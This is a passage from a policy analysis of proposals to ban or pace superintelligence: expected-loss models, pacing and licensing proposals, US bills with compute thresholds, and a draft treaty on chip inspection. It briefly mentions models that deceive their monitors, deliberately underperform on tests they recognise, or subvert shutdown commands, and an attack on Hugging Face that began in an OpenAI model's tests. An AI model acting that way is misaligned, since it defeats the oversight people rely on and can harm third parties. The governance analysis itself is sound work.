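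The claim that a ban would hold is the most doubtful of the five. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Chinese reaction supports Scott Kupor's point that other countries would continue if the United States slowed down.

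Supporters of a ban can answer that neither government wants to lose control of its own machines, and that rivals have agreed to destroy weapons before. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but far from a ban. Few companies lead at the frontier, too, and if Alberto is right that two American ones dominate it, American law could slow the most advanced work for a while without anyone else's consent. How long that would last depends on how far behind the others are, and on whether inspectors could detect a secret project.

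### How likely a ban must be to hold

Someone who accepts the first four claims can still reasonably oppose a ban that is likely to fail.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% without a ban. A ban that holds cuts it to 2%, but one that fails raises it to 15%, because the careful developers stop while a less careful one carries on. Disaster does 100 units of harm, and the delay does 5 units because people wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

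Without a ban, the expected loss is 10 units. If the ban holds with probability *q*, the expected loss is

*2q + 15(1 − q) + 5 = 20 − 13q*

This is less than 10 only if *q* is greater than 10/13, or about 77%. If the delay costs 2.5 units instead of 5, the ban needs only about a 58% chance of holding. In general, a ban that lowers the risk when it holds and raises it when it fails is worth having if

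*q > (f − r + d/L) / (f − h)*

where *r* is the risk without a ban, *h* the risk if the ban holds, *f* the risk if it fails, *d* the cost of delay and *L* the loss from a disaster. If the right-hand side is 1 or more, even a ban that is certain to hold isn't worth it.

The answer changes a great deal with the inputs. All of these are illustrative:

| Assumption | Risk without a ban | Risk if it holds | Risk if it fails | Cost of delay | Chance of holding needed |
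|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 2% | 15% | 5 | 77% |
| Delay costs half as much | 10% | 2% | 15% | 2.5 | 58% |
| Delay costs nothing | 10% | 2% | 15% | 0 | 38% |
| The rival is much more reckless | 10% | 2% | 25% | 5 | 87% |
| Researchers learn little during the ban | 10% | 6% | 15% | 5 | Never worth it |
| Disaster is nearly certain | 95% | 10% | 95% | 5 | 6% |
| Disaster is very unlikely | 1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5 | Never worth it |

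Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. On that view, a ban is worth trying for even if it will probably fail, because superintelligence built by a reckless developer would be hardly worse than superintelligence built by a careful one. Someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely would reject even a ban that was sure to hold. The two sides could therefore agree on how well treaties and inspectors would work and still disagree about the ban.

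Officials who warn about China mostly dispute how likely a ban is to hold and how great the risk would be if it failed. Amodei shares their concern about authoritarian states, but he also disagrees with supporters of a ban about how much safety research can achieve while development continues. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation because they don't think anyone can estimate these probabilities well enough to base policy on them. Their doubt is reasonable, but a government that allows development without estimating the risk is still betting that the risk is low enough.

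For simplicity, the example assumes that a ban either holds completely or fails completely. But a ban that fails to stop a secret project might still delay it by several years. If researchers used those years well, the risk after a failed ban could be lower than 15%, and the ban would need a smaller chance of holding.

### What economists and Bostrom add

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out how much risk a society should accept for faster growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In one of his examples, AI raises income by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can switch it off after *T* years. People value a year of life at six times a year's consumption to begin with, and each further doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being. Society then chooses *T* to maximise

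*e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)*

The first part is the chance of survival, and the second is how good life is for the survivors. The best *T* is 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three risk of extinction.

That answer depends on people still caring a lot about extra money once they are very rich. If extra money loses value faster as people get richer, as in another standard version of the model, the best *T* drops to between four and five years and the total risk to about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about when to stop, because they value extra money differently or expect different benefits from AI.

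In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, who signed the Statement, and Todd Lensman model a society that doesn't know how harmful a new technology will be but learns over time. Some industries may be unable to go back to older methods once the harm appears. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster has happened. When the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly. This supports caution, but society in the model learns while it waits, so the result doesn't support a stop during which nobody learns anything. The model is also about using a technology, and superintelligence might be dangerous before anyone uses it.

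Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, has reached different conclusions about delay depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people alive today. Nearly all of them will die of age or disease unless medicine improves enormously, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, even when the risk is high.

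If the loss from delay is almost zero, as in Bostrom's 2003 paper, the ban in the earlier example needs only a 38% chance of holding to be worthwhile. His 2026 paper treats the loss as large. If each year of delay is as bad as one percentage point of added risk, a ban that is certain to hold and cuts the risk by eight points is worth at most eight years of delay. The Statement, however, sets no maximum length for its ban.

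The brief pause in Bostrom's plan comes at the most dangerous moment, when a company has an extremely valuable system and rivals are close behind. Researchers would learn the most from a pause then, because they could study the system itself. But developers would also be hardest to stop then, so his plan, at least as much as a ban, needs a reliable way to stop them.

### Pacing instead of prohibition

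Many people inside AI companies want to slow development without prohibiting it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

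In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a particular jurisdiction. A ban is the extreme case under this definition. The project suggests that it may be good to start with American rules before an international agreement.

Amodei's September essay adopted the letter's title phrase and proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said pacing does not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI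 development*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. Evaluators would be embedded in each company. The law would limit recursive self-improvement and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei still called a pause or stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

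His speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. If it takes 180 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by half. If AI eventually cut the work to a few days, the wait would become the main limit, allowing at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait or four with a 90-day one. So the rule has little effect now but would have much more in a runaway. But four generations a year might still be too many for anyone to check properly, and Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast".

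His objection appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the same article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked much of the essay, complained that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted would do none of this. Representative Ro Khanna wants to go further than Amodei and ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His ban would prohibit a method of building AI, however capable the resulting system. One advantage is that a legislature could describe the method, since it already exists in part, but it would have to decide how much help from AI a human researcher may have.

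Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This would help against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests.

In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),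 Altman described this as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, then

*perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)*

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute and is hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens in the same way.

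Perplexity is a poor guide to how a model compares with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, though nobody thought those models were superintelligent. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make a model better at long tasks without improving its perplexity. OpenAI recommends using other evaluations as well, and regulators would have to rely mainly on those to decide how far beyond people a model is.

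In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI was more specific about checking in 2023, when it proposed an international authority that could inspect and audit the most advanced projects. It also suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

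Still, the head of a leading developer accepts that there should be a limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A signatory of the Statement could agree with that, but the two sides differ over who has to be convinced that control is secure and whether building should stop in the meantime.

Pacing also changes the calculation for a ban, because the alternative to a ban may be paced development rather than an unrestricted race. Suppose pacing cuts the risk from 10% to 7% and the delay adds only one unit of loss. The expected loss is then 8 units instead of 10, and the ban in the starting example needs about a 92% chance of holding to do better. If pacing achieves nothing, the ban needs only a 77% chance. Much of the practical argument for a ban is therefore that milder rules won't work.

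### When a licence amounts to a ban

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue against case-by-case approval. They say scientists and regulators don't know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. A regulator that approves models anyway may give dangerous work a "stamp of approval".

The test's error rate matters most here. If developers apply for licences for five dangerous models and the test wrongly passes each with an independent probability of 20%, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. With an error rate of 1%, it is about 5%. A strict standard of proof doesn't help if the regulator can learn little about the danger from the evidence developers submit.

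A licensing law has the same immediate effect as a ban if it requires proof that nobody can yet supply, applies before training starts, and has a regulator who refuses every application without it. Under those conditions, a law that requires developers to prove that superintelligence can be controlled would stop all work on it today. This is roughly what Russell means when he denies that the Statement is a ban. A law that requires approval only before release would not stop the work, because developers could still use the system in-house.

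A licensing system and a ban create different incentives, even when they stop the same projects. A company that can win a licence has a reason to pay for safety research, since the first to prove its system safe gets the market. It has as much reason to press the regulator to accept weaker proof, and that pressure grows with the money at stake. Under the Statement, the prohibition would end for all companies at once, so each would gain less from paying for the proof, and governments might have to fund the research. A single company would also find it harder to get an exception.

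The second condition for lifting the ban, public support, has no counterpart in ordinary licensing. Drug regulators judge whether a drug is safe and effective, not whether the public wants it to exist. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable, a licensing office would have to approve it, but the Statement's supporters would still ask whether people wanted to live with it. In an October poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, but 57% called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Some of the opposition would probably remain even if superintelligence were proven safe.

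## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the bills that would let a regulator stop a model

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have written a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out Astra, and introduced it later that month as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Three rival bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would allow development to continue but let a regulator stop a dangerous model.

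### What the bill would forbid

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, has two main restrictions. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, whereas the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is not permanent. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models.

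A system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems that "surpass human intelligence", could overthrow governments or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The summary is probably a better guide than this statement to what the sponsors want, because it sets out a formal definition. It also treats resistance to shutdown differently, as a fault for developers to remove under the agency's supervision.

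The choice between "match" and "surpass" could decide whether the ban covers models already on sale. Here is how a court might apply each wording to four imaginary systems, with the Statement's much narrower description for comparison:

| Imaginary system | "Match or exceed" across a broad range | "Surpass human intelligence" | The Statement: far better than all humans at essentially everything |
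|---|---|---|---|
| Equals an average adult at most office tasks | Probably | No | No |
| Equals leading experts in most fields but beats them in none | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Beats every expert at mathematics and programming but runs a business badly | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| Far outperforms everyone at nearly everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sanders and Casar don't specify in the summary which humans a system has to match. If they mean average adults, today's leading models may already qualify. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. A judge might decide the sponsors had experts in mind, but a developer would want to know the standard before starting work.

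The word "surpass" has the opposite weakness. A company could build a system equal to the best human experts, run a million copies at once, and argue that no single copy surpasses them.

The second part of the definition depends on what the system could do to people, so it doesn't require comparing the system with them. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The best defence of such broad wording is that a company would design its products to fall outside a narrow definition. The Biological Weapons Convention is broad for the same reason.

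### The pause and its threshold

The pause would end when the agency had its rules and reviews in place, regardless of how much researchers had learned about controlling AI. A president who wanted to end it could publish weak rules within months, and Congress could prolong it for years by withholding the agency's money. To tie the end of the pause to a working safeguard, as at Asilomar, Congress would have to specify in the bill what evidence reviewers must require.

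A pause also needs a definition of advanced AI, which the summary lacks. Legislators usually define it by training compute. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while the FRONTIER Act sets it at 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The lower figure would reach well beyond the latest models. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights anyone has been able to download since July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

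*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

A two-year-old model used nearly four times the EU's threshold for training compute. Most of the leading models released since then have probably crossed it too, but nobody can give an exact count because many developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

Drafters must also decide whether the pause covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If fine-tuning is exempt, a developer could keep improving a model it had finished the day before the law took effect. If it is covered, a pause at 10^25 operations would stop a university from adapting its copy of Llama and a developer from correcting a model's harmful behavior. The new agency is also supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which is often done by fine-tuning. The law would therefore need an exception for repairs, and inspectors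 would have to distinguish repairs from improvements.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will fit under a threshold *T* after

*t = ln(C/T) / ln g* years.

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives these times:

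| Compute the capability needs today | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^27 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

Suppose the first dangerous system would take 10^26 operations to train today. A pause on training runs above 10^25 would prevent anyone from building it for about two years at the slower rate. After that, someone could train it within the limit. The pause might slow the decline in the computation required, because researchers often need large training runs to test whether a new method works. But they could still do plenty of research on smaller models.

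The agency could lower the threshold every year. To keep up with threefold annual progress, it would have to go from 10^25 to about 10^24 in two years, and the rule would cover more and more small developers, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A threshold can therefore help inspectors decide which projects to look at first, but it can't by itself define what is forbidden.

### Proving a capability before the system exists

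The summary of the permanent ban defines superintelligence partly by what a system "exhibits", and a model exhibits nothing until a developer has trained it. If prosecutors have to wait for the finished system, they can enforce the ban only after someone has built what it was meant to prevent.

Prosecutors could charge a developer with attempting to build superintelligence, since the bill's penalties also apply to attempts. American courts generally require proof of intent for attempt charges, and a company's statements to investors that it is building superintelligence would be some evidence of that intent. But a company with good lawyers would stop making such statements and describe its next model as something else, such as a programming assistant.

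Forecasts would help a little. Developers can use small training runs to estimate fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular skill, such as deceiving the people who monitor it.

Testing during training is probably the most workable answer, and the agency would have authority to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". Suppose human experts score 80 on a set of tasks, and the law forbids any system that reaches 80. The tests can be wrong by 5 points, and a model can gain up to 10 points between tests. The agency would have to stop training at a measured score of 65, because the true score might be 70 and could reach 80 before the next test.

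A developer would complain, with some justification, that the agency had stopped a model well short of the legal limit. Yet the margin might still be too small, because a model could gain more than 10 points between tests, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Testers would also have to give the model tools and extra training, since the definition includes systems that someone could easily modify.

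### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Under the bill, individuals who violated or tried to get round the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Such penalties would make it easier to deter a company that might not get caught. In the payoff table for companies A and B, a $30 billion fine deters racing only if the chance of detection is above two thirds. If a company caught racing instead loses its whole share of the market, A does better by pausing when the chance of detection is above 22% if B pauses, or above 40% if B races. The regulator could therefore miss more than half of the violations and still make pausing the better choice.

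This works only if companies know what is forbidden. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand, and a jury may hesitate to send an engineer to prison over the meaning of "a broad range". The severe penalties make a precise definition more important, but the bill's definition is its weakest part.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. However, an act of Congress can't oblige other governments to agree.

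### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Lawmakers who don't want a ban have moved towards stronger regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

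The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. A dash means that they mention no such provision.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| **Who can block a model** | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval before release | The government |
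| **Federal safety standards** | Binding | Licence required for release | None binding |
| **Limits on capability growth or recursive self-improvement** | The regulator may impose them | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| **Liability** | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties | – | – |
| **Stronger state laws** | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
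| **Start** | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | – | – |

SAFE is the strongest of the three on dangers that arise before release. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, while a company that was denied a MONITOR licence might still be able to run its model in-house. Government testing would require enough skilled staff to work inside every leading developer, and the EU's AI Office shows how hard that may be. But Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has a different testing bill, says the independent organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

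SAFE would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, a power that comes close to a partial ban on development. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would have the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold. If CAISI let a developer double its training compute each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, its effective compute would grow sixfold each year. If AI researchers made algorithms improve even faster, capabilities could grow uncontrollably while the developer stayed within its limit. Limiting capabilities directly would avoid this problem but require much better tests.

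The liability rule might help a victim like Hugging Face, which would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the attack. It would add little deterrence against a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay.

The biggest weakness Hashim and colleagues find in SAFE is the 18-month wait before most of its rules take effect. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, those rules would begin in January 2029. With efficiency tripling each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the signing would need only about 2 × 10^25 by then.

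The commerce secretary's emergency orders would cover part of the gap. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of FRONTIER similarly let the secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official could use such a power against a model that was already spreading between data centres. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July probably wouldn't have counted as an immediate danger, though stopping the evaluations then would have prevented the attack a week later.

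All three bills would leave room for stronger state laws, including California's plan to let the state shut down dangerous models. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision would instead override only weaker state laws.

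### Two narrower bills

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to 20 million dollars a day. A company with 50 billion dollars in annual revenue takes in about 137 million a day, so it could afford to defy the order for a long time.

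Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model has dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. An overworked agency could therefore let a dangerous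 model through by accident, whereas a delay under an ordinary licensing law keeps the product off the market.

### Why a data-centre moratorium is a different measure

In March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres. A ban on superintelligence would instead restrict what people may do inside them.

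A company can train a dangerous model in data centres it already has. Suppose a developer uses a fifth of its computers for its largest training run and the rest to serve customers. It could make the next run four times as large by using four fifths of its computers. If algorithms also became three times as efficient in a year, that run would have twelve times the effective compute of the last. The developer would lose a lot of business, but it might accept the loss if it expected the new model to be worth far more.

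The moratorium would also stop many harmless projects. Hospitals, banks and scientists use AI data centres too, and a new data centre might only run existing models that answer customers' questions.

A construction moratorium would be easier to verify than the superintelligence ban because an inspector can see a construction site. One lasting several years would probably slow frontier development, since developers have relied on ever more compute. But they could build in other countries, and new chips would let them do more in the same space.

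Many supporters of limits on data centres have other aims. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) links public hostility to data centres mainly with their use of energy and water. One House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need, but a company could comply with it and still train a system that nobody could control.

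### Supporters and critics

Casar responded to Dario Amodei's plan for slower development by posting that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. As written, the bill would require almost as much judgement as a licensing system, even though a flat ban is supposed to avoid the problem of regulators approving models they don't know how to judge. An official would still have to decide whether each new model fell under the ban.

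The bill's foreign policy section partly addresses Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but the domestic ban would take effect regardless of what other countries do. A ban limited to superintelligence would preserve many of the benefits of AI that he also points to, but the pause could hold back all of the most advanced models, including safe ones.

Some organisations that favour a ban also want ordinary regulation. On 16 September, the Future of Life Institute joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for, as a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). SAFE comes closest to meeting these requests, while the revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards.

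President Trump has rejected even milder proposals. In September he suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". His administration also helped defeat a Republican-sponsored bill in Utah that would mainly have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A White House office called the bill "unfixable".

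### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show how many people voted because of superintelligence and how many because of their electricity bills.

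The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each house to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted in favour.

SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act had a more influential one, Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, but he has not formally joined the revised version. The superintelligence ban has no apparent way to get the votes it would need to override a veto.

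If the present Congress doesn't pass these bills before it ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed before then, and he will have more influence afterwards because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. Democrats disagree about who should write AI laws. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

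A measure has a better chance of becoming law if Congress attaches it to a bill the president wants to sign. Members of both parties are trying to add tighter controls on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to a company suspected of supplying China. A requirement to report AI incidents, or a narrow emergency power to stop a model, might pass this way, but a permanent ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not, because several of America's most valuable companies are competing to build it.

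## What an international ban would have to inspect and enforce

Congress can forbid American companies to build superintelligence, but Chinese companies would still be free to try. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead and every other country could join. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

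### The training limits

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on training computation without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would only have to prove how much computation the developer used.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
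| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. The inspectors' organisation could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could grant exceptions, even above 10^24, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

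These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly three times the limit, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly 40 times the limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and because algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect.

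### Why chips are the point of control

AI developers need chips, data, skilled people and good algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while AI chips are expensive physical objects that only a few factories can make.

The draft measures computing power in H100s, after a Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Anyone could keep up to 16 of them, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If a training run uses 40% of their capacity, 16 chips deliver

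*16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second*

At that rate, 10^24 operations take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and that less precise arithmetic doubles that peak. Few people would attempt a run of either length.

A government that hid 1,000 chips could reach the same total in 29 days. Better algorithms would help anyone evading the ban, because the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations today.

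| | 16 chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Today's algorithms | 5 years | 29 days |
| After one more year of progress | 1.7 years | 10 days |
| After three more years | 67 days | 1 day |

A model of that size is probably harmless today, so the limit leaves a margin. If the first dangerous system needed 10^26 operations, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to train it with today's algorithms. To train it quickly, a cheat would need something like 100,000 chips. After three more years of algorithmic progress, 1,000 chips could train it in about three and a half months. Enforcing the treaty would therefore require both finding hidden chips and slowing the progress of algorithms.

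### Registering and inspecting the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared sites. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

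Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because they are large and use so much electricity. Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 as well. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The legal limit of 16 is therefore far below what anyone can reliably detect, and it is unclear whether the 1,000 chips in the example would be found.

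New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, and the treaty would require any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor to stop making AI chips.

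Inspectors would also have to know what registered chips are doing, since the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them would make it impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Controls built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but reliable ones could take two to five years to develop, and inspectors would have to work on site until then.

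Military and intelligence agencies would object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, so the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. But a government would be most likely to hide a project at those sites.

A country that suspected another of hiding something could request a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would first have to agree unanimously, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country such a veto.

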